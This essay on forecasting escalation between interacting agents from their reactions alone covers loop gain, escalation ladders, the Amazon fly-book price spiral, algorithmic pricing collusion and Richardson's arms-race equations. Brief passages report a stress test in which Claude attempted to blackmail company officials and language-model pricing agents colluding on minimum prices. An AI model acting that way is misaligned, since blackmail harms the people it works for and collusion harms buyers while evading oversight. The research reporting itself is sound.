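# Predicting escalation between interacting AI agents without knowing their objectives

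## What is being predicted, and what it means not to know the objectives

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out, often for hours without a person approving each one. These agents increasingly interact with agents that belong to someone else. When two of them get in each other's way, each may respond by interfering with the other, and the conflict may escalate. Escalation is a rise, over successive exchanges, in the severity of what agents do to each other. (In IT operations the word also means handing a task to a human, which is not the meaning here.) People who studied war, labour disputes and quarrels between neighbours tried to forecast escalation long before software agents existed, and most of the available concepts come from their work.

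Suppose two companies share a code repository hosted by a third. One company's agent sets a timeout in a file to 30 seconds, and the other company's agent sets it back to 60. The first agent changes it again and locks the file. The second agent removes the lock and revokes the first agent's write access. The host's staff can read a log of who did what to which file, and when, but they can't read either agent's instructions, and neither company has explained what it wants. The staff want to predict whether the conflict will die down, continue at this level for weeks, or end with one agent deleting the other's files.

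The staff do not know the agents' objectives. An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about. An agent's owner may have written it down, or training may have instilled it. People and states may simply want it. The staff can use the log to make a reaction-only forecast, which is a prediction of the conflict's course based on observed reactions, with no assumption about objectives.

### Scoring severity

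To say that a conflict is escalating, an observer has to rank acts by severity. The best-known ranking is the "escalation ladder" that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs in seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. The rungs between include "Confrontation of Wills" (rung 4), "Large Conventional War" (rung 12) and "Barely Nuclear War" (rung 15), according to the British magazine Prospect.

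In extracts that the Hudson Institute has put online, Kahn describes the ladder as a list of options, not a forecast. There are many paths between a small crisis and all-out war, and a conflict need not follow any particular one. He also thought the thresholds mattered more than the individual rungs. For example, Daniel Post of the US Naval War College told Prospect that more air sorties in the war in Ukraine are "not really escalation", whereas a Russian strike on Nato supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

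Friedrich Glasl, a conflict researcher and consultant, based his scale on more ordinary disputes, mainly in business. Its nine stages run downwards, and Das Goetheanum's *Nine Stages Down* lists them in three levels. On the first level, both sides can still win. Positions harden, debate polarises, and the parties turn from words to deeds. On the second, one side can win only if the other loses. The parties recruit allies, attack each other's standing and then make threats. On the third, both sides lose. They strike limited blows, then attack everything that sustains the opponent, and finally accept their own destruction as long as the opponent is destroyed too. Smyth (2012), in *Escalation and Mindfulness*, stresses the thresholds in this scale too. Parties may hold back from crossing a threshold, but once they cross it, the conflict is more intense and harder to control.

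Either scale reduces a log to a series of numbers and loses much of the information in it. The numbers rank severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than another. Rung 12 is worse than rung 6, but not necessarily twice as bad, so an observer who wants to do arithmetic on severity needs a measured quantity, such as hours of work destroyed.

A single severity score also misses how far a conflict spreads. Kriesberg (2010), in *Conflict*, separates the intensity of a fight from its scope, meaning the number of groups and people in it. The two agents could carry their dispute into fifty more files without acting more harshly, and the severity score would not change.

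How finely the scale is divided also matters. In *On Stages of Conflict Escalation*, Allwood and Ahlsén (2015) compared five stage models, including Glasl's, and concluded that no single number of stages is correct for all conflicts. They then divided clashes in televised political debates into their own phases. The reply to an attack, the repeated counterattacks and the climax with both politicians shouting all matched Glasl's "debate" stage, so his scale would have shown no change as the quarrel got worse. They also point out that most of the models have no stages for de-escalation.

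Glasl's scale is more awkward for a forecaster who does not know the objectives, because many of its stages describe states of mind. According to *Conflict Stages and Dynamics*, on the peace-research website Irenees, the parties at first trust that they can solve the problem, from the seventh stage they no longer see each other as human, and in the ninth their only goal is to eliminate the opponent. Anyone who places a conflict at stage nine is therefore making a claim about what the parties want. The host's staff can score actions such as edits, locks and deletions, but they should not use labels that assume objectives they cannot determine.

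The two sides may not share a scale of escalation. Kahn drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder beside his American one, and Prospect describes the Soviet ladder as worryingly different. If one agent treats a lock on a file as routine and the other treats it as an attack, the observer's score for how escalatory the lock is will predict neither response well.

### Reaction strength and loop gain

A reaction function is the rule, exact or probabilistic, that determines an agent's next act from what the other agents have just done. Reaction strength is how much that next act changes for each unit of change in another agent's last act. In the simplest case, the agent multiplies the other's last act by its reaction strength. If its reaction strength is 0.8 and the other agent destroys ten hours of its work, it destroys eight hours of the other's work.

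Suppose agent A destroys ten hours of agent B's work. Each agent then responds in turn by destroying a fixed multiple of the work it just lost. An exchange is one act by A and one reply by B.

| Exchange | A's act, both at 0.8 | B's reply, both at 0.8 | A's act, both at 1.2 | B's reply, both at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
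| 4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 43.0 | 51.6 |

If each reply is 0.8 times as severe as the act before it, the conflict has almost died out after five exchanges. If each reply is 1.2 times as severe, the last one is about five times as severe as the opening act. The opening act is the same in both cases, and the figures in the table are calculated without any assumption about A's or B's objectives.

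The loop gain is the product of the two agents' reaction strengths. In a linear model with positive reactions, disturbances grow if the loop gain exceeds one and die out if it is below one. It is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the calm case and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 in the escalating case, and A's act changes by that factor from each exchange to the next. Because the loop gain is a product, one agent's reaction strength alone is a poor guide to the outcome. If A answers with 1.5 times what it suffers and B with 0.6 times, the loop gain is 0.9 and the conflict fades, although someone who watched only A would have expected it to grow. If B answers with 0.7 times instead, the loop gain is 1.05 and the conflict grows slowly.

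Some real conflicts depart from this arithmetic because they neither grow nor fade. Smyth mentions neighbours who keep up a sullen silence for twenty years without violence or a lawsuit. Multiplication alone would keep a conflict level only if the loop gain were exactly one, and it is very unlikely to stay there for twenty years. Something else must be holding such conflicts steady, and Smyth suggests opposing forces, such as a strong personal norm against violence. For a software agent, the limit may simply be its permissions. If they allow it only to edit, its reactions cannot go beyond editing.

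The other departure is chance. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes in an essay on interacting agents that those built on language models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input does not always lead to the same output. The reaction function is then a set of probabilities, and the reaction strength is an average. Suppose each agent has an even chance of ignoring each action against it, which ends the conflict, and otherwise replies with 2.4 times the severity. The average reaction strength is 1.2, as in the right half of the table, and the average severity of B's fifth reply is again 51.6 hours. But of every 512 such conflicts, 511 will on average have stopped by then, and the one still running will have reached a severity of more than 26,000 hours, so a forecast of "moderate growth" would describe none of them.

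### Why an observer may not know what an AI agent wants

The most obvious reason an agent's objectives may be unknown is that its instructions are private. An owner typically gives an agent standing orders that other parties never see. These orders can conflict without anyone intending it, as they did for three Claude agents in a software experiment by Anthropic. Game theorists would count such orders as part of a player's type, which is the set of private facts about the player that others can only assign probabilities to.

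Reading an agent's instructions would not be enough to know its objectives, because training also shapes what it pursues and how. SIPRI imagines two states that deploy cyber agents, one to attack and the other to defend. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive intrusions gain more access. The defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than staying passive, and the two escalate without orders from either state. Knowing that the defender was told to "protect this network" would be a poor guide to how it behaves. There is some evidence that agents' behavior can depart from their instructions in practice. In controlled stress tests that SIPRI cites, Anthropic's Claude attempted to blackmail company officials while pursuing seemingly harmless business goals.

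Objectives can also change with the context, so even a correct account of what an agent wants may go out of date. An agent may start to pursue something else halfway through the log after reading a new message from its owner or a document that changes its understanding of the task. Human conflicts have the same difficulty. Kriesberg observes that the reasons for continuing a fight are not identical to the reasons for entering it.

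### Onset, course and ending

Predicting escalation can mean predicting whether a conflict will start, how it will run once it has started, or how it will end. Scholars of conflict separate these questions. Dennis Sandole, for instance, distinguishes initiation, escalation, controlled maintenance and possible termination. A method that predicts one of these well may be useless for the others.

The multiplying agents show why. If neither agent has yet done anything hostile, there is nothing to multiply by 1.2, so two agents with a dangerous loop gain can share a system indefinitely without conflict. The first hostile act has to come from outside the reaction function, perhaps from clashing instructions or an accident. According to Kriesberg, scholars have reached no consensus on a theory of which underlying conditions produce open conflict.

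The arithmetic also has no end point, since the acts shrink forever without reaching zero at 0.8 and grow without limit at 1.2. Real conflicts end when one side gets what it wanted or gives up, when both find the stalemate too painful, or when someone intervenes. Kriesberg notes that a settlement is likely to reflect some moderation of one or more adversaries' goals, which ties the ending quite directly to objectives. In the Hudson Institute extracts, Kahn adds that one aggressive party is enough for a quarrel, but an agreement usually takes two unless one side surrenders totally.

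Records of reactions ought to help most in predicting the course of a conflict, partly because five exchanges between the same two agents provide nine replies from which to estimate reaction strengths, but only one beginning and at most one ending.

### Do reactions carry all the information?

The argument that escalation can be predicted without knowing the agents' objectives starts from the fact that agent A's objective can affect agent B only through A's actions. If an observer knew A's complete reaction function, meaning how A would act in every situation it could meet, then knowing A's objective as well would not improve the forecast.

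Much of the writing on human conflict also tends to explain escalation by how the sides respond to each other. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *When Conflict Can't Be Resolved* (2013) describes Glasl's steps of escalation as the product of an inescapable logic of response to the other side. Smyth cites Morton Deutsch's "crude law of social relations", which says that people who believe someone is hostile behave in ways that may make that person hostile. He adds that parties in an escalating conflict all think they have no choice, and so risk causing the outcomes they fear. When nobody wanted the outcome, even a perfect list of what everybody wanted would not have predicted it. Objectives are also hard to establish. Kriesberg points out that the antagonists frequently dispute what their fight is about, and so do analysts. Both sides can usually agree on actions, such as who deleted which file.

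Those who think objectives indispensable can accept the logical point and still deny that it helps, because nobody has the complete reaction function. A log records only an agent's responses to what has happened so far. In the earlier example, where an agent keeps resetting the time limit to 30 seconds, its owner may have told it to keep that value at 30, or to keep the other company's agent out of the system. While the dispute stays in that one file, both instructions could produce the same log, line for line. Two different objectives are observationally equivalent when they produce the same behaviour in every situation observed so far. Once the other agent gives way and moves to a different directory, the conflict is over under the first instruction, but under the second the first agent follows.

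Kahn's work also supports this view. He treats every rung as a decision among several options, and in the Hudson Institute extracts he writes that what most often deters a side from escalating is fear that the other will react or overreact. That restraint depends on a guess about the future, so it may end when the guess changes, without any warning in the record of earlier acts. Mild acts can also have a hostile purpose. In Kahn's example, Hitler deliberately avoided provoking the British after the Battle of France in order to weaken their will to continue the war. A forecaster who scored only the severity of German acts in those weeks would have concluded that the conflict was winding down. The Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that continued escalation is particularly likely when a side faces a threat to its existence or is losing at the current level of fighting. Whether a side is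 losing depends on what it is trying to achieve.

The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* takes a less tidy position, in which opponents' choices and contingency can make escalation either more slippery or more rigid than expected. That seems right, and it suggests that the two camps really disagree about how long a reaction function will stay stable. Both can agree that reactions have causes and that a stable reaction function is useful. A reaction strength of 0.8, measured while two agents could only edit each other's files, may predict next week's edits very well. Whether it still holds once one of them gains permission to delete files depends on why that agent was holding back, and the edit log may not record the reason.

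## Two pricing programs that drove a book to 23 million dollars

A forecast made from reactions should work best when the reactions never change. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers who let software set their prices came close to this. The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology from 1992 that had gone out of print. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy a copy and found 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping.

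Raising a price is hardly hostile, so this is escalation only in a loose sense. It is still a good first case because each program set its price in response to the other's, and we can do exact arithmetic on prices in dollars.

### Two rules and their product

The two sellers traded as profnath and bordeebook. On the first day, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's. The next day both prices were nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other, and by the end of that day bordeebook's had risen to $3,536,675.57, again 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

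These two factors are the reaction strengths, and the loop gain is their product, 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429. Both prices therefore rose by almost 27% with each daily cycle and doubled about every three days. An observer who looked only at profnath's factor, which is just below one, would have expected prices to fall.

After n cycles, bordeebook's price is its starting price multiplied by 1.268429 to the power n. Based on Eisen's first figures, that starting price is $1,730,045.91 × 1.270589, or about $2,198,177. The starting price dates to 8 April, counting back ten daily cycles from the peak on 18 April.

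| Cycles completed | profnath, calculated | bordeebook, calculated | bordeebook, as Eisen recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting price) | $2,198,177 | 1.270589 × $1,730,045.91 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 5 | $5,680,525 | $7,217,612 | |
| 10 | $18,651,735 | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

The calculated peak is $34 too high, an error of less than two parts in a million. That accuracy depends on knowing the factors to several decimal places, because any error in them compounds. Kent Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) rounds bordeebook's factor to 127%, which gives a forecast of about $23.59 million for the tenth cycle. This is roughly $110,000 too low, but would still be good enough for most purposes.

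The forecast works because each program applied one fixed rule with no randomness, and anyone could calculate the single number in each rule from public prices within two days. Neither program capped its price, which also helped. Eisen remarks on the missing "sanity check", and without one the programs reacted at $20 million exactly as they had at $2 million. If bordeebook's software had capped its price at $10 million, the early prices would have led to the same forecast, but it would have failed after the sixth cycle.

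### The sellers' objectives and the reset

Eisen wondered what the sellers wanted. He assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a tiny margin. Bordeebook was harder to explain, since a seller that always charges more than its rival would seem to guarantee itself no sales. It might have had a copy and hoped buyers would pay extra for its much longer record of good reviews. Eisen preferred the explanation that it had no copy. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy it elsewhere and send it on, so it needed to charge well above what it would have to pay.

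The calculation uses none of this. As long as profnath keeps its copy on sale, the two explanations of bordeebook's behaviour can't be distinguished by observation, and both give the same price after ten cycles.

If profnath's copy disappeared, bordeebook would have nothing to buy and pass on, so it could go on offering the book only if it had its own copy. The Daily Parker's *Amazon's $24m book*, a blog post of 23 April 2011, reports that profnath no longer seemed to have the book and that bordeebook was asking $977. This counts slightly against Eisen's preferred explanation, that bordeebook had no copy, although its program may just have left an old listing in place.

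Knowing the rules was not enough to predict when the climb would stop. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.27059 times as much. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had noticed. His post cannot have alerted them, because *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates it to 22 April. Left alone, the two rules would have taken the price past $1 billion on 4 May.

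Knowing the sellers' objectives would have improved this part of the forecast only somewhat. Under any of Eisen's explanations, the sellers were trying to make money from a book, and nobody was going to pay $23 million for it, so a person who looked at the listing would lower the price. But a forecaster could not have predicted from the objectives when someone would look. If we apply the same pricing rules backwards from 8 April, the price reaches an ordinary level, such as $135, about 41 days earlier. If the climb started there, nobody at either business had corrected it for about six weeks.

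The exact forecast also failed after the intervention. Starting from $134.97 on 19 April, the old factors give $349 four days later. On 23 April Anderson found the price at $237.19, and The Daily Parker reported bordeebook's price as $977. The old rules would not have produced either price from $134.97. The price was rising again, as a loop gain above one would suggest, but someone had probably changed a rule or a price by hand, and two days of prices would no longer have been enough to predict later ones.

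### How matching can start a price war or prevent one

Many commercial pricing tools let a seller match its competitor's price. If two programs match each other's prices, each has a reaction strength of one, so the loop gain is also one. The programs then keep whatever price they start from.

Now suppose one of them charges a dollar less than its rival each time. The other still matches, so the price falls by a dollar per cycle until it reaches the floor. The matching program follows the same rule in both cases, and it keeps prices high against one opponent and helps to drive them down against the other. The loop gain does not reveal the difference, because the one-dollar cut is a constant that does not depend on the size of the rival's price. (Richardson's equations for arms races also have a constant of this kind.)

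*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules with 966 people in 483 pairs. Each participant used a dashboard, modelled on commercial ones, to choose a starting price and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale. The pair's programs then played a game of 50 periods against each other, taking turns to change price. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, and costs were zero. The cheaper seller made the period's one sale, and a coin toss settled ties. There were five games, and participants could revise their programs only between games.

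The average market price was 3.43 when the dashboard gave no help. In another group, the dashboard recommended matching from a starting price of 10 and let people select this strategy with one click, and the average rose to about 5.28. Only 40% of the programs in that group used matching, so many people declined the offer. Much of the increase came from higher starting prices. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues controlled for the lower of each pair's two starting prices, the differences between dashboard versions were no longer statistically significant.

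The starting price affected only the scale of the climb in the book case, because the loop gain was well above one, but it decides the outcome when programs match each other's prices. It therefore matters to anyone forecasting from the programs' reactions. In the experiment, the version of the dashboard and a score for how leniently both programs priced explained about 30% of the variation in market prices. Adding the starting price raised this to 48%. The score is only a crude summary of the programs' rules. An observer with both complete sets of rules and both starting prices could have calculated each game exactly, apart from the coin tosses.

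Whether a seller undercuts a matching program depends partly on how far ahead the seller looks. Suppose two sellers charge 10 and each earns 5 per period on average. If one repeatedly undercuts the other by 1 and the other matches each cut, the undercutter earns 9 in the first period, 4.5 after the match, then 8, then 4, and so on down to the floor. For eleven periods, its total earnings exceed what it would have earned at the old price. Over all fifty periods, however, it earns only about 100 instead of 250. A seller should therefore start a price war if it is concerned with the next ten periods, but not if it is concerned with all fifty. How far ahead a seller looks is part of its objective, and knowing this before the first cut would change the forecast considerably.

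### Pricing agents that adapt

The programs so far follow rules that a person chose. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that work out their own through Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, and the entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

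new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the program mostly picks prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest entry.

In the main experiment, two such programs with identical costs set prices simultaneously. They chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered only the last period's prices. That makes 225 possible situations and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 table entries. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, sessions took 850,000 periods on average to settle.

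The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. Nobody had told them to collude, and they had no way to communicate. When one cut its price, a period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. Disturbances around the high price therefore died out, much as they do when the loop gain is below one.

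The punishments seem to have kept prices up. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish, learned to set almost competitive prices. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit. Lowering that weight, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the share of the extra profit from over 80% to 16%. Since δ is part of the program's objective, someone who knew it could have made a fair guess at the final price level before the first sale. Early prices would have been nearly useless for this, because the programs were still choosing largely at random.

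The later record often does not show how the programs would respond to a price cut. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both programs charged constant prices in 64% of settled sessions, and a log of constant prices covers only one of the 225 situations. High prices do not prove that a program would punish a price cut, either. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory also kept prices above the competitive level, perhaps because they had failed to learn a better strategy. An observer can distinguish programs that would punish a price cut from those that would not only by seeing or causing one.

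Because the programs learned so slowly, the result is limited evidence about real markets. At profnath's rate of one price change a day, 850,000 periods would take over 2,300 years. The programs began raising prices much earlier than that, and real software can change prices far more often, but Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open question.

Agents built on language models need no such training period. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. In a one-round game, textbook theory predicts that sellers will undercut each other until almost no profit is left. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round,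 one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When the agents had no direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public list of offers.

Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or the price levels for this game, so it is hard to judge how strong the collusion was. Still, an observer who knew only that every agent wanted profit could easily have predicted a price war instead.

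Hillenbrand and colleagues provide firmer evidence for the same point. They had language models design pricing programs for their 50-period game and told every model to maximise its own average profit. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than unaided people did. GLM-5 with extended reasoning produced the highest prices of any group, human or model. The reasoning models mostly chose programs that started with a high price and then matched the rival's. Because every model had the same objective, any forecast of prices had to be based on the rules each model picked.

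The average price also depended on which models were paired. Across 75 pairs covering all the model configurations, it was 3.55, not statistically different from the average for unaided people. In the 15 of those pairs where both models used extended reasoning, it was 5.20. Anthropic likewise attributes the collusion in its game to agents behaving alike. In another of its experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both are worse off if both do it, and they all betrayed each other at the same moment. Sellers that similar might also abandon a high price together, and no one could predict this from a log of perfectly matched prices.

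## Richardson's equations for arms races

Governments have no exact rules like those programmed into the two booksellers' software, but Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) thought their spending on arms might roughly follow a rule. He was a Quaker physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather and turbulence, and he began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His book *Arms and Insecurity*, which brought his arms-race model to a wide audience, came out in 1960, after his death.

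The idea behind the model was already common. Lord Grey, British foreign secretary when the First World War began, later wrote that arms on one side make arms on the other unavoidable, and that great armaments lead to war. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) compares the equations with supply and demand in economics. Most later analysts have organised their thinking about arms races around Richardson's equations, and much of the work on rival explanations began as criticism of Richardson.

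### The two equations

Call the two states A and B, and let x and y be their levels of arms, such as annual military spending. The equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The first term on the right, ky, is A's reaction to B's arms. Richardson called k a "defence coefficient", and a larger k means A arms faster against the same threat. The second term, −ax, slows A down as its own arms increase, because they are expensive and tiring to keep up. The last term, g, stands for A's grievances against B, such as resentment of a treaty, and does not depend on either side's arms. A contented state has a negative g. B's equation works the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

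If both grievances are positive, two fully disarmed states begin to rearm at the rates g and h. Unlike the multiplying agents, they need no first hostile act to start a race.

The words "defence" and "grievance" refer to motives, but Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explains that these motives are supposed to be common to mankind and that only the numbers differ from nation to nation. A forecaster therefore needs the six numbers and the current levels of arms, but not an account of what a particular government wants. Richardson did not claim that this was realistic. He called the treatment a "caricature", and in *Arms and Insecurity* he wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith finds that remark enigmatic. On one reading, it limits the model to governments that do not deliberate.

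Some governments have announced something close to a reaction function. Before the First World War, British policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so a foreign observer could have predicted the British response to a new German battleship without knowing the reasons for that policy.

### When arms settle and when they run away

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the pair gives the equilibrium:

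x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Whether arms move towards this point or away from it is a separate matter. Suppose that A's arms are off balance by X and B's by Y. The grievances cancel out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now look for a disturbance that changes at a constant proportional rate r, so that dX/dt = rX and dY/dt = rY. Then (r + a)X = kY and (r + b)Y = lX, and multiplying the two gives

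(r + a)(r + b) = kl

Arms levels are stable when ab > kl. In that case, the left side already exceeds kl when r is zero, and a positive r only makes it larger, so both solutions for r are negative and any disturbance dies out. If ab < kl, the left side is below kl when r is zero and reaches kl at some positive r, so a disturbance can grow.

The condition ab > kl is the loop-gain condition in another form. Each extra unit of B's arms eventually leads A to hold k/a extra units, and each extra unit of A's arms eventually leads B to hold l/b extra units. The product of these two reaction strengths, kl/(ab), is below one exactly when ab is greater than kl.

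Suppose a = b = g = h = 1 and both states start from zero. If k = l = 0.9, the loop gain is 0.81 and each side settles at 1.9/0.19 = 10. If k = l = 1.1, the loop gain is 1.21. The equilibrium is then at −10, which the states can't reach by arming, and their arms grow without limit.

| Years | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.9 | Each side's arms, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
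| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

After a year the two races are only about 10% apart, and with real budgets an observer could easily mistake one for the other. When the loop gain is this close to one, a small error in estimating the reactions can reverse the forecast.

In the stable race, doubling both grievances doubles the final level of arms to 20. In the unstable race, positive grievances only affect how soon the growth becomes large, but negative ones can prevent it. Suppose k = l = 1.1 again, but both states are content, with g = h = −1. The equilibrium is now +10 each. The states disarm if their arms start at 9 each but race if they start at 11 each, even though neither has a grievance against the other.

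An observer of that second race would probably conclude that at least one side was hostile, and would be wrong. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's own view that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, meaning a large k or l and not a large g or h. (Later writers call this the security dilemma, in which one side's protection makes the other less safe and so provokes a response.)

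The forecast also depends on what a state reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which each side responds to the gap between the two arsenals, so that A's first term becomes k(y − x). With a = 1, g = 1 and k = 1.1 on both sides, arms now settle at 1 instead of growing forever. This version is stable for any positive coefficients, and Richardson rejected it as inadequate because arms races do occur. A state that wants parity will presumably respond to the gap, while a frightened state may respond to its rival's whole arsenal. Budgets that rise together would look similar in either case for a while.

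Adding a third state can make a stable situation unstable. Suppose each of three states has a fatigue coefficient of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6. Any two of them alone have a loop gain of 0.36 and would settle, so someone who studied each pair separately would predict stability. When all three interact, each state's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue coefficient, and all three arm without limit.

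Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, show that a third party can also have the opposite effect. They model a peacekeeper as a state whose involvement grows with the other two's aggression and reduces it. With some parameter values, aggression rises and falls in an endless cycle, which Richardson's two-state equations cannot produce. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) reports that reactions that are not proportional can produce chaotic motion, but only if neither nation has an absolute advantage over the other. In chaotic motion, tiny initial differences lead to quite different courses, so even someone who knew the reaction functions perfectly could not forecast such a race far ahead.

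### Four data points before 1914

To test the model, Richardson treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The lecture notes reproduce the defence budgets he used, shown here in millions of pounds and totalled for each alliance.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
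| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

Because the alliances were similar in size, he assumed that they had the same reaction and fatigue coefficients. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

Richardson also treated each side's exports to the other as a sign of cooperation, so he subtracted them from that side's arms and assumed that they were constant. On these assumptions, the yearly rise in the total budget should form a straight line when plotted against the total.

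The four points lie close to a straight line. None is as much as £1 million from it, and Richardson called the fit "marvelously good". The slope is about 0.73 per year, so k is greater than a and the race is unstable. The line crosses zero at about £195 million, which Richardson interpreted as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. The alliances spent £199 million in 1909, about £4 million more than that. Over the next four years the excess grew to about £10, £20, £44 and £94 million, slightly more than doubling each year.

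Four points are very little evidence, even if they lie close to a line. They come from only five yearly totals, and Richardson could adjust both the line's slope and its crossing point. A series that accelerates smoothly will often look fairly straight on such a plot, whatever is driving it.

The totals also don't show who was reacting to whom. If the alliances had the same coefficients, the gap between their budgets should have moved towards a fixed value, more slowly each year. Instead it widened at an increasing pace, from £31 million in 1909 to £34 million, £41 million and £51 million, and then narrowed to £44 million. France and Russia accounted for three quarters of the increase up to 1912, and Germany and Austria-Hungary for more than half of the increase in the final year. That could be a delayed German reaction or a decision Germany made for its own reasons, and we can't tell which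 from five annual figures.

Richardson's equations model arms budgets and include no decision to use force, so even a perfect forecast of the budgets would not have predicted war. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could end in war, but Smith notes that it could in principle end in bankruptcy. Richardson also knew that some conflicts had begun without an arms race. In 1951 he counted only three great arms races in history. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third, the Cold War, was still going on. It later ended without a war between its two main rivals. Richardson thought three cases were too few for any reliable statistical conclusion and turned to an analysis of motives instead. Since governments build arms partly to intimidate their enemies, he included a term for submissiveness.

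### Do states' budgets respond to each other?

Longer records let researchers test whether rivals' budgets are connected. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of states that scholars commonly proposed as arms races. They used statistical tests of causality to check whether one state's past spending helped predict the other's, after accounting for the other's own past spending. The two budgets were independent in most pairs. In the rest, the states did seem to respond to each other, but the data did not support Richardson's form of the equations.

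This is a serious problem for forecasting from reactions, because experts had picked out these pairs as races. In most of these cases, a forecaster would have done as well by extending each budget separately, even though two budgets that rise together look like a reaction. Smith adds that a state's arms in one period are typically a very strong predictor of its arms in the next, so such a forecast is hard to improve on.

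Several different models can fit the same data, which economists call an identification problem. Exponential growth in two countries' military budgets may come from mutual reaction, from arms industries and armed forces pressing for more money inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas rejected mutual reaction altogether as an explanation and argued that armament follows the self-centred needs of national policy.

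A single coefficient can have several meanings. Richardson took a to be fatigue, but Smith points out that it could also be the speed at which a state moves towards a desired level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation gives the same forecast under each interpretation, as long as nothing else changes. But if a recession begins, a state held back by expense will probably slow its spending more than one held back by bureaucracy.

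The remaining choices give researchers a lot of freedom. They can measure arms as spending, as a share of national income or as a number of warheads, and the exchange rate they use to compare two budgets can change the result. They must also choose the time lag and which other variables to include. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, question whether speaking of an arms race is meaningful in data pooled from many countries.

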